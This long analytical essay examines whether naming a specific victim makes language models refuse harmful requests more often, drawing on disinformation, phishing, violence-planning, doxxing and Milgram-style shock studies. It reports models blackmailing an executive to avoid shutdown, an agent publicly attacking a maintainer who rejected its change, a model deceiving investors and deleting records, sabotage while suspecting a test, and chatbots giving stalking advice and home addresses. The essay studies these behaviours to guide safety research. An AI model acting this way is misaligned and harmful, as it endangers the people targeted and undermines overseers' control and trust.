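So the experiment needs about 1,560 independent prompts with a name and as many without. Detecting a rise to 60% would take only about 380 in each condition, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter. By the same formula, Ko and colleagues, with 20 cases for each kind of data, could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if it reached almost 40%.

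The prompts have to be different requests, because asking the same question ten times mostly measures how consistent a model is. Jordan found that precision depended on the number of items, not repeats. For example, if the answers to a repeated prompt have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,560 answers from asking 156 prompts ten times each provide about as much information as 190 independent prompts.

Testing each request both with and without the name can considerably reduce the sample needed. The 1,560 figure assumes that the requests with names are unrelated to those without, but in matched prompts each request serves as its own comparison. Suppose that adding the name changes the model's decision on 15% of requests, turning 10% into refusals and 5% into compliance. Refusals still rise by five points overall, but about 470 matched pairs would be enough to detect that rise. The reduction would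 be smaller if the name changed more decisions in both directions for the same overall rise, and it would disappear if the two answers were unrelated. A 15% rate of change is a reasonable guess, since paraphrasing a sentence changed 14% of the medical answers in Yang and colleagues' study, but a pilot would have to measure the rate for refusals.

Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones requires even more prompts. Suppose a name raises refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 55% and leaves refusals of harmless ones at 5%. A study would need about 1,860 unmatched prompts in each of the four conditions to show that the name raises refusals more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

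The base requests should also be borderline, so that adding a name can either raise or lower the refusal rate. Khorramrouz and Levy's annotators classed 86% of a sample of responses as refusals, which leaves little room for an increase. If a model refused almost nothing, a name could hardly make it more willing.

An ordinary research budget would cover all of this. With 1,560 base requests (312 for each type of harm), the five targets, two levels of hostility and two purposes, each model would receive 31,200 prompts. Khorramrouz and Levy sent 32,800 to each of their models.

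## Why can more detail about an audience make models more compliant?

Researchers have run experiments as large as a test of naming would need, but they varied the audience instead of the victim. They asked models for disinformation, such as a false news article about vaccines, and in some requests described the people who would read it. Most models were more likely to comply when the request described the readers. If details about victims had the same effect, naming Helen Marsh would put her at greater risk.

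The article deceives its readers, so they are victims too. But a request to tailor it to rural residents describes them as an audience and names no individual. Adding that these residents are proud, self-reliant and wary of outsiders doesn't identify anyone either. They are still statistical victims, because nobody knows which of them will believe the story.

### The first experiment

For *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Aneta Zugecova and colleagues asked six models in late 2024 to write articles supporting six false stories. Three were about health (for example, that planes spray chemtrails) and three were about politics (for example, that Ukraine hosts secret American bio-labs). The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Nemo, Vicuna 33B and Falcon 40B.

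Each request specified no audience, named a group, or named a group and included a paragraph about it. The seven groups were students, parents, seniors, rural residents, urban residents, European conservatives and European liberals. Each model wrote three articles for every combination, which gave 2,268 texts.

Zugecova and colleagues report that refusal rates fell from 5.2% to 4.5% to 3.5% as the detail about the audience increased. These seem to be shares of all 2,268 texts, because they add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13%. Each level of detail accounts for a third of the texts, so the rate within each level would be three times as high.

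| Audience in the request | Reported rate | Estimated rate within the level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Group's name | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Name and description | 3.5% | 10.5% |

On this reading, a full description reduced refusals by about a third. However, about five in six of the refusals came from Gemma. Based on the published counts, Gemma refused roughly 77% of requests without an audience and 60% of those with one, while the other five models together refused about 3% and 2%. The comparison also uses few prompts. A request without an audience is the same whichever group it is paired with, so each model apparently answered only six such prompts, 21 times each. Zugecova and colleagues warn that something else, such as prompt length, may explain the result.

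The researchers also tried five fuller reader profiles, such as a senior in the countryside who likes gardening and healing herbs. They used three of these with the chemtrail story. Models refused most often when the reader was an urban student who liked exercise, and much less often when she was an urban mother interested in natural parenting. So the particular reader may matter as well as the amount of detail. But the profiles describe types of people, not real individuals, and the researchers compared them with the broader groups only on article quality.

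### A larger study in four languages

*A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 324 false stories and 150 reader profiles. Each profile combined one of six countries, one of five generations and one of five political positions, so some described far-left or far-right children under 13. Eight models produced almost 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi.

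A model counted as fully compliant only if it wrote the article without a warning or disclaimer. On average, models fully complied 78.2% of the time without an audience and 82.2% of the time with one. The last column of the table shows how often each model's texts reflected the reader's country, generation and politics.

| Model | No audience | With audience | Tailoring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 91% |
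| Vicuna 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% | 41% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.6% | 93.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% | 72% |

Compliance rose in seven of the eight models, so this time the effect did not depend on just one. Gemma had the largest rise in percentage points, but the change in Mistral Nemo was arguably bigger, because its refusals and disclaimers fell by two-thirds. Claude hardly changed, and Llama became slightly less compliant.

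The two studies may have found effects of roughly the same size. Leite and colleagues describe their average rise of four points as larger than the earlier study's 1.7 points, which is the difference between 5.2% and 3.5%. If those percentages are shares of all the texts, the earlier effect was about five points.

The effect varied by language. Compliance rose by 7.8 points in English, 3.9 in Russian and 3.3 in Portuguese, but only 0.1 in Hindi.

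The longer requests not only described the reader but also told the model how to adapt the article, for instance by drawing on local culture, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the description. An article with a disclaimer didn't count as full compliance, so some of the rise may come from models leaving disclaimers off articles they would have written anyway.

Some of the false stories name a real person, which is closer to naming a victim. Models refused 54.8% of prompts that mentioned Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, far above their overall refusal rate. Prompts that mentioned Adolf Hitler or "Nazism" had the same refusal rate to two decimal places, probably because all three terms appear in the same story. The models may have objected to what that story alleges, whoever it names, so the high rate may not show that a name makes models cautious.

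### Does the result hold on newer models?

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) in ten languages. The requests specified European conservatives, urban residents or no group.

The newer models in this set refused very few requests. Llama 3.3 70B refused 1%, compared with 32% for Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma 3 27B refused 3%, compared with 21% for Gemma 2 27B. All three Qwen3 models refused almost none. Half of the requests were for texts that argued against the false stories, so the refusal rates for disinformation alone could be up to twice as high. Even so, describing the audience could hardly make these models more compliant.

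Macko mainly analysed how well the models tailored their texts and whether software could detect them, so the study doesn't settle whether specifying an audience still affects refusals. Every request also specified a social media platform, such as Telegram, so even requests that didn't name a group gave the model some idea of who the readers would be.

The opposite problem arises when a chatbot refuses every request, because the test then can't show whether audience detail would weaken its refusals of less blatant ones. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026) tested six commercial chatbots on health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable.

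It is therefore unknown whether the effect persists in current models. To find out, researchers would need to test borderline requests with and without an audience.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that describing an audience makes the request resemble ordinary marketing. Copywriters routinely adapt texts to age groups and regions, and nearly all of that work is harmless, so the description may make the user's intent look more innocent. The descriptions that Zugecova and colleagues wrote would fit this explanation well, because they were based partly on chatbots' answers about what a political marketing specialist should know about each group. The paragraph on seniors mentions chronic illness, frailty and isolation, which could be weaknesses to exploit, but marketers also study their customers' worries.

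Another possibility is dilution. The alarming part of a request makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt, so the model may react to it less. If so, adding harmless text of the same length on any topic should reduce refusals.

The best available test of this found the opposite. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models 176 harmful tasks that required several steps and tools. In one condition, the user first introduced themselves as a project coordinator who liked reading, films and occasional travel. This biography made models refuse more often, even though it had nothing to do with the task.

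| Model | Refusals without the biography | Refusals with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3% | 94.9% |

The biography also made several models refuse more of the harmless versions of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's refusals of these rose from 27.8% to 38.1%, so the biography seems to have made it more cautious in general. Yildirim's biography was only a few lines long and described the user rather than a reader, so a longer passage might still dilute a request. But the results are evidence against the idea that harmless text reduces refusals just by being present.

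The differences between languages are also hard to explain by dilution. Leite and colleagues wrote their requests in English and told the model which language to write the article in. The added text was therefore almost the same in every case, but it raised compliance by 7.8 points for articles in English and by almost nothing for articles in Hindi.

The remaining explanation is that a detailed request gives the model more requirements to meet. Instruction tuning rewards models for meeting every requirement, so when a request specifies a tone, local references and a political slant suited to the audience, the model may focus on those and give less weight to whether it should write the article at all.

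The evidence that the effect depends on working through the brief is mixed. In Leite and colleagues' study, six of the eight models tailored their texts least well in Hindi, where the audience had almost no effect on compliance, which fits this explanation. But the models that tailored best did not show the largest rises in compliance. Claude had a tailoring score of 72% and plenty of room to become more compliant, yet its compliance rate rose by less than a point. Gemma's tailoring score was only 45%, and its compliance rate rose by ten points.

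An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by adding different passages of equal length to the same harmful requests. The table shows what each explanation predicts for refusals.

| Passage added to the request | Resembles marketing | Dilution | Detailed brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts about the user | No change | Fall | No change |
| A description of the readers, with no instruction to tailor the text | Fall | Fall | No change |
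| Demanding rules about structure and style, with no audience | No change | Fall | Fall |
| An instruction to tailor the text to readers who are easy to fool | No change or rise | Fall | Fall |

Yildirim's experiment resembles the first row, but it found a rise in refusals, which none of the three explanations predicts. More than one explanation could be true, perhaps in different models. The marketing explanation has the least evidence against it, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

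The answer affects what these studies imply about named victims. If audience detail works by making a request look like marketing, we have little reason to expect a name to have the same effect in a request to humiliate someone, because advertisers don't usually write attacks on private people. If it works by focusing the model on the details of the brief, a user who supplies Helen Marsh's habits, friends and recent embarrassments might well get more help than one who supplies nothing, but her name alone would add too little detail to matter much.

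### Tailored fraud messages

In most fraud, the person who reads the message is also the person who loses money, so describing the audience also describes the victim. This makes fraud a good test of whether audience detail still lowers refusals when the harm to the reader is obvious. A limited search found no study that compares requests to defraud a described person with the same requests aimed at the general public.

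Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent six models 240 requests for deceptive messages aimed at older people. The four types of request differed in how the user justified or presented them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests of one or more types.

Every request was aimed at older people, so we can't tell from these rates whether mentioning older people made the models more or less careful. Most of the models complied even though the audience was vulnerable. But one type of request didn't state a criminal purpose, so models that complied with it may not have recognised it as fraud. Such messages could cause harm. When Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 (11%) clicked on a link.

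A more recent paper, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), varied the victim in a small marketplace scam. Ten models played the seller across 1,200 conversations with four types of simulated buyer, from credulous to guarded. The buyer's type seems to have shaped the buyer's replies but not the seller's instructions. Any difference in results between buyer types would therefore partly reflect how easy each buyer was to fool, as well as how willing the seller was to cheat them.

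The buyer kept their money in 339 (72%) of the 472 conversations where the seller's reasoning or messages identified the situation as a scam, so recognising the scam didn't always prevent it. Some of those 339 buyers may have kept their money because they were suspicious rather than because the seller held back.

A more direct test would request the same fraudulent message, using the same method, for anyone, for retired people, and for one particular retired person. If models refused less often when the target narrowed from anyone to retired people, but more often when it narrowed again to one person, they would be treating the group as a market while recognizing the individual as someone the fraud would harm.

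## Does a specific target stop models in realistic tests?

Most of the experiments so far used short requests that researchers wrote to compare conditions. Other testers tried to imitate real misuse. Campaigners posed as teenagers planning attacks, journalists asked for the addresses of real people, and researchers gave models control of a simulated shock machine or a company founder's laptop. These tests usually involved a specific victim or place, but the testers rarely varied it. The results can therefore show whether a specific target is enough to stop a model, but not how much difference it makes. A chatbot that helps with 90% of requests aimed at a particular person might help with 80% or 99% of the same requests without a specific target.

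### Planning an attack

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Killer Apps*, a report on a test it ran with CNN to see whether chatbots would help users plan violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, testers posed as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations. The test produced 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot.

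The testers first hinted that they were planning an attack, then asked about locations and weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of these hints, such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the slang of incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women. Some of the later questions would have been harmless on their own, since plenty of people need a map of a school or the address of a politician's office. To refuse these questions for the right reason, a chatbot had to connect them with what the user had said earlier.

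The chatbots helped the user in about 75% of responses overall. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses and often suggested a crisis helpline. Each chatbot gave 72 responses, so the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is only two responses, but the gap between those two and ChatGPT is much too large to be chance.

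The scenarios involved both identified victims, such as a politician whom someone wants to assassinate, and statistical victims, such as the pupils at a school or the worshippers at a synagogue. The pupils and worshippers are statistical victims even if the attacker has chosen the building, because nobody knows which of them would be hurt. Each chatbot's headline rate combines all the scenarios, so we can't tell from it whether chatbots were more careful about a politician than about a school. Separate rates would not settle the question either, because the scenarios also differ in the type of attack, the number of people in danger and how easy the information is to find. For example, politicians publish their office addresses so that people can visit or write to them.

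In these examples, neither type of target reliably stopped the chatbots. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence. According to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), the help also included politicians' office addresses. DeepSeek gave rifle advice to a user who had asked about the assassination of politicians, and wished them a "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

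Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, went further and encouraged violence in seven cases. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* describes two of them, in which the chatbot suggested using a gun on a health insurance company's chief executive and assaulting a politician the user had said they disliked. Both targets were individuals, which resembles the finding that people can be harsher to an identified person they blame. But CCDH presumably chose these examples because they were shocking, and a chatbot that plays characters may simply go along with whatever the user seems to want.

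Gizmodo described the test's findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The testers used only two accounts, one in the United States and one in Ireland, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The 72 responses per chatbot cover only 18 scenarios, so they are not independent. A single assistance rate also doesn't distinguish giving out a public address from the much more serious act of recommending a weapon.

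The lack of harmless counterparts is a bigger problem for the question about targets, because Claude may have helped rarely partly because of the general caution that Claude Opus 4.5 showed in Yildirim's experiment. According to slides on the EU site Better Internet for Kids (2026), Claude refused after detecting violent intent, which suggests that it was responding to the conversation and not just the topic. Asking the same final questions after an innocent conversation would test this.

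Several of the companies said they had made their chatbots safer since the tests, and the largest developers have since replaced their models. The rates describe late 2025 and may no longer hold. The danger is still real. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* recounts that OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in a Canadian school shooting months before the attack.

A repeat of this test would be much more informative if the testers ran each assassination conversation three times, once with a named politician, once with "a politician" and once with no target mentioned until the last question. The clues and the questions about weapons would stay the same. Any difference in the answers about weapons could then be attributed to the target, because those answers don't depend on whose address the user needs.

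### Finding a real person

In late 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph of his front lawn on X. A user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, where it was. Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk* reports that Grok identified the house as Portnoy's and posted a specific address in Florida. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, found that a street-level image of that address appeared to match the photograph. (Doxxing is publishing someone's private details without their consent.) The user's question didn't name anyone or express hostility, so it gave little sign of harm, but Grok's reply still disclosed where a particular person lived to anyone reading the thread.

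Grok did the same to people who are not famous. Cluley (2025), in *Privacy concerns raised*, describes how reporters at the news site Futurism gave the free version of Grok the names of 33 private individuals. The prompts were very short and gave no reason for wanting the information. Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports that Grok gave out accurate, current home addresses. The OECD's monitor of AI harms classes these disclosures as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened (*Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, 2025).

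A chatbot with web access can't look up someone's home address without a name, so adding a name could raise compliance simply by making the request possible to answer. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all refused, at least at first, when its tester asked for "someone's home address". These refusals don't show that the four chatbots protect addresses better than Grok, because reporters gave Grok real names, while EPIC's tester named nobody and so none of the four could have revealed an address. A fair comparison would give every chatbot the same list of names, with the consent of the people on it, and check the answers against their actual addresses.

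Users may not have to ask for private details. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* records a report that Grok published an adult performer's legal name and date of birth unprompted. The performer said she had worked to keep both private. She also said that accounts impersonating her appeared afterwards, along with stolen copies of her work under her legal name.

The closest documented case to planning harm against a named person also involves Grok. In a second test, Dupré asked for advice on stalking and on how to find and approach particular people, and Grok gave detailed stalking instructions. For a real celebrity, it linked to hotels on a map where it said the user could "surprise" them, and suggested when to wait outside. In terms of the five levels of target specificity, the request named a person and Grok added the place and time. A test that records only how much detail the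 user supplies would not capture this, so testers should also record how specific the answer is.

These reports come from journalists who were looking for failures, and they cover one company's chatbot at one point in time. They don't show how often Grok would have refused, or whether it would have written the stalking advice more readily for an unnamed target. But they do show that a real name does not work as a safeguard on its own. The requests in the address tests also showed no sign of hostility, so a chatbot can protect people from such requests only if it treats a private person's address as sensitive no matter who asks.

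A name can even prompt a verbal attack. In July 2025, Grok singled out the surname "Steinberg" on an X account. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that the name was Jewish and repeated antisemitic stereotypes (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Nobody had asked Grok to plan anything against the account's owner, but the episode is an extreme example of a model reacting to the group a name suggests.

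At other times Grok has protected a particular person. The headline of Engadget's report refers to a hypothetical choice in which Grok preferred a second Holocaust to harming Musk. Grok is much more likely to have chosen this because Musk owned the company that built it than because he was an identified victim and the millions of others were statistical ones, so the choice is little evidence of how it would treat Helen Marsh.

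### Giving electric shocks to "Bob"

Harmful requests rarely include a victim who responds, but versions of Milgram's obedience experiment for language models do, because the learner complains as the shocks get stronger. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early version, had a model simulate 100 participants, 75 of whom gave every shock, compared with 65% of Milgram's participants. The researchers also wrote a different obedience scenario, because Milgram's could have been in the model's training data. Developers released the model before they trained chatbots to refuse in the way they do now.

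*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 newer models that anyone can download. The model plays Alice, who has to press the next of 12 numbered buttons whenever Bob makes a mistake in a memory task. Both Bob and the experimenter follow a script. Bob barely notices the first shocks, calls the seventh and eighth very painful, and begs to stop after the ninth and tenth. After the eleventh, he no longer responds. If the model refuses, the experimenter insists, up to five times in a run. The next refusal ends the run.

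They varied three features of the experiment:

- Whether the model could see the comments it had made on earlier turns, or only whether it had pressed the button.
- Whether the experimenter's last attempt at insisting included a threat to shut the model down.
- Whether the program pressed every other button on the model's behalf and recorded it as the model's own choice.

These combine into eight conditions, and each model went through each condition 30 times, for a total of 2,640 runs. The victim was Bob in all of them. The table shows how many runs out of every 120 ended with the twelfth and strongest shock.

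| Model | Earlier comments visible | Earlier comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 113 | 117 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84 | 99 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 83 | 119 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 | 66 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 models gave the strongest shock at least once, so neither Bob's name nor his pleas guaranteed a refusal. But the paper's title makes the models sound more obedient than they were. Only 800 runs (30%) reached the last button, and three models accounted for 615 of them. In the condition most like Milgram's, with the comments visible, no threat and no forced presses, 65 of 330 runs (20%) reached it, and the other eight models accounted for only two of those.

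Changing what the model could see of its own past had more effect than threatening to shut it down. Removing the comments raised the overall share from 25% to 36%, mostly because of DeepSeek and Gemma. Forcing every other press raised it from 26% to 35%. The shutdown threat made almost no difference, at 406 runs with it and 394 without. Pihlakas and Dagohoy hypothesize that models tend to continue a pattern they find in the conversation, and that the models' own expressions of doubt help to break it. Their results fit this hypothesis, but they did not run significance tests.

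Some of the compliance also came from the software around the model. Each reply had to begin with a word showing whether the model had pressed the button or refused. If the program couldn't find either answer, it discarded the reply as unreadable and asked again, up to ten times. Between a third and three-fifths of GPT-OSS-120B's replies were unreadable. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, but haven't confirmed it. If they are right, the program threw away many refusals and kept asking until the model complied or refused in the correct format. Developers who build agents often handle unreadable replies the same way, so their systems might also discard a model's objections to hurting a particular person.

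The point at which models first refused hints at what they were reacting to. In the condition most like Milgram's, MiniMax first refused at button 1.4 on average, before Bob had felt more than a barely perceptible shock, so it was evidently reacting to the task rather than to his suffering. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B didn't refuse until about button 9.7, around the time Bob first begged to stop. His pleas may have prompted their refusals, but the shocks got stronger as his complaints increased, so the models may have been reacting to the strength of the shocks instead.

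Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, reports much higher obedience. In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, he describes 80 runs with two versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The models were told that a real student was in the next room, and were not told that it was a simulation. The model continued to 450 volts in 79% of the runs. When asked afterwards, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones.

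If each of the four models had 20 runs, all of them, including Kimi, must have given the last shock at least three times, since 79% of 80 runs is about 63 and three models could account for only 60. Yet Kimi K2.5 never gave it in 240 runs of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment. The two groups may have used different versions of Kimi. The difference may also be due to prompting, because when a model refused on the basis that it was an AI system, Ben-Zion's team told it to imagine that it was human. As in Raiyan's donation experiments, the model may then have been predicting what a human participant would do, and the well-known result is that most human participants obeyed.

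Neither experiment seems to have varied the victim. Pihlakas and Dagohoy always used Bob, and Ben-Zion mentions only a student. Both victims are identified, like Milgram's learner. The name "Bob" adds little, especially since Alice and Bob are stock characters in computer science examples, which may lead a model to treat the situation as made up.

This gap would be easy to fill, because Pihlakas and Dagohoy have published their code. Someone could rerun the experiment calling the victim "the learner" instead of Bob, then using a full name such as Helen Marsh, then adding a few facts about her life. Another version could leave the victim undecided until after the model presses the button, like the partners in Small and Loewenstein's card experiment. The most interesting version would make the learner someone the model had worked with earlier in the conversation, because Milgram's participants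 were much more reluctant to shock a friend or relative than a stranger.

The model's status relative to whoever gives the order may also matter. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that lower-status agents in simulated conversations between AIs were more likely to follow harmful requests. In the shock experiments, the experimenter is always in charge. A test that changed the victim would have to keep this relationship the same. Otherwise, if the learner were described as a professor, the model might refuse to shock her because she seemed to outrank the experimenter.

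### When nobody asks for the harm

In all of these tests, someone asks or orders the model to do something. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported simulations in which models chose a victim themselves. Models acting as agents blackmailed a named, fictional executive to avoid being shut down, though no one had instructed them to threaten him.

Blackmail and stalking both require a particular victim. Blackmail, for example, involves using knowledge about a person to threaten them if they don't cooperate. For these harms, tests can compare different ways of describing the same person, such as by name or by job title, or with and without details about their family, but they can't compare an identified victim with a statistical one.

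The same kind of harm has since happened outside a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad access to someone's computer and accounts. The attack was useful to the agent because the victim was a real person with a name and a reputation.

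Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour by later models in the original blackmail simulations. Because improvement on a published test may not carry over to new situations, they looked for other failures in 14 models from six developers. One of the scenarios they found involves a user who wants to deceive named victims.

In this simulation, GPT-5.5 works on Marcus's laptop as he closes down his company. Marcus asks it to tell investors that they will share $180,000. GPT-5.5 checks the names of all 11 investors and sends each a notice. The company's files show about $217,000 in its accounts, a $35,000 payment to Marcus himself, and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice until she approves the figure. When an investor asks why the sum looks low, GPT-5.5 drafts a reply that blames ordinary closing costs and leaves out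 the payment. It then deletes the payment from the records at Marcus's request. It finally refuses when he asks it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting to make it look as if the board had approved the payment.

By that point, GPT-5.5 had written to every victim by name and received a direct question from one of them, but neither stopped it. It refused only when Marcus asked for something different, to fabricate a board's approval. This is what one would expect if the model judged each task by what it involved rather than by who would lose money.

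In other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 behaved differently. In one, it recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send the notice. In another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, passed the facts to the lawyer, and then warned investors by name not to rely on what it had told them. It did this after Marcus had told it to stop. The investors were identified in every run, so that can't explain why GPT-5.5 deceived them in one and tried to protect them in another. The main difference was how clearly it recognised the fraud. But GPT-5.5 could warn the investors only because it had their names and addresses. It couldn't have warned unknown members of the public.

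Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until failures appeared, and chose these transcripts because they were striking. The transcripts show what a model can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Models may also suspect that the victims aren't real. In another of the simulations, where an agent had a chance to sabotage a research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and models from other companies in at most 2 of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project about as often when it voiced the suspicion (7 of 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 of 8), but that is too few runs to rule out an effect, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. This is a particular problem for research on named victims, because a model that takes "Bob" or "Marcus" for a fictional character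 has little reason to avoid hurting him. Testers can't ethically use real victims for most harms, but they could check whether models cause less harm when the victim has a plausible personal history than when the history is obviously invented.

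## Why would a name change a model's answer?

A user who asks how to find where someone lives may want to trace an old friend or to stalk a former partner. A name doesn't settle which, but it is evidence about the user's intent if malicious and innocent users supply names at different rates. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is how many times more often a feature appears in malicious requests than in innocent ones. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds of malice:

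*odds after seeing the feature* = *odds before* × *likelihood ratio*

Suppose 2% of these requests are malicious, and a private person's name appears in 60% of the malicious ones and 20% of the innocent ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so a name raises the odds of malice from 2:98 to 6:98, and the probability from 2% to about 6%. Now suppose users voice hostility towards the person in 20% of malicious requests and 0.1% of innocent ones. That likelihood ratio is 200, which on its own raises the probability of malice from 2% to about 80%. The table applies these figures to 100,000 requests.

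| What the request contains | Malicious requests | Innocent requests | Chance of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| No private name | 800 | 78,400 | 1% |
| A private name | 1,200 | 19,600 | 6% |
| Hostility | 400 | 98 | 80% |

A model that refused every request with a private name would turn away about 16 innocent users for each malicious one, so a name alone is weak evidence of malice. Whether a 6% chance of malice justifies a refusal also depends on how much harm an answer could do. If the model refused every hostile request, it would turn away one innocent user for every four malicious ones, but this assumes that only 0.1% of innocent users vent their anger. If 1% did, the chance that a hostile request was malicious would fall from about 80% to 29%.

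When a request contains both a name and hostility, the correct calculation multiplies hostility's likelihood ratio of 200 by the name's likelihood ratio among hostile requests. That second ratio equals the overall ratio of 3 only if hostile users are no more likely than others to supply a name, among both malicious and innocent users. The product is then 600, and the chance of malice is 92%. But people are usually angry with somebody in particular. If 90% of hostile requests include a name, whether they are malicious or innocent, the name's ratio is 1. The name then adds nothing once the model has seen the hostility, and the chance of malice stays at 80%. The name's ratio could also be more than 3, for example if innocent users mostly vent about companies while malicious ones name a person.

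The ratio also depends on the task. A fraudster who wants a template to send to thousands of people has no reason to name any of them, while someone writing to their own landlord does. For that kind of request, a name might be evidence of innocence. So even a model that used the evidence perfectly wouldn't always refuse requests that include a name more often.

### More suspicious or more accurate?

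A name might make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as in the invented Model A, or just more likely to refuse both, as in Model B. In signal detection theory, the first change is a higher *d′* and the second is a lower *c*. In Model B, naming Helen Marsh raised refusals from 60% to 80% for harmful requests and from 5% to 15% for harmless ones.

Model B looks like the cruder of the two, but its behaviour is almost exactly what Bayes' rule recommends when a name has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the odds of malice pass a fixed level. If a feature with likelihood ratio *L* then appears in a request, and is unrelated to the rest of it, the model should lower *c* by

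*Δc* = ln(*L*) ÷ *d′*

With *L* = 3 and *d′* = 1.9, *c* should fall by 0.58. This would raise Model B's refusal rates from 60% to 80% and from 5% to 14%.

Matched prompts can't show the benefit of such a shift because they add the name to harmful and harmless requests alike, which removes the link between names and malice that made the name informative. If names appeared in 60% of malicious requests and 20% of innocent ones in real use, Model B would refuse 72% of malicious requests and 7% of innocent ones overall, giving a *d′* of about 2.1, compared with 1.9 if it ignored names. The gain is small, and innocent users who mention a name would be refused three times as often. Still, a fall in *c* in a matched test doesn't prove that a model is using names badly. To judge that, experimenters would also need to know how often names appear in real malicious requests.

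Models can become more likely to refuse without any evidence about the user. In their November 2026 study of system prompts, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that *c* averaged 0.55 when the instructions stressed answering and 0.30 when they stressed refusing. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, that change alone would raise refusals from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. By the formula above, a feature would need a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 to justify that change, but the requests were the same in both conditions.

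The type of instruction accounted for 29% of the variation in *c* that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in *d′*. The choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in *d′*, so the ability to tell requests apart seems to depend mostly on the model.

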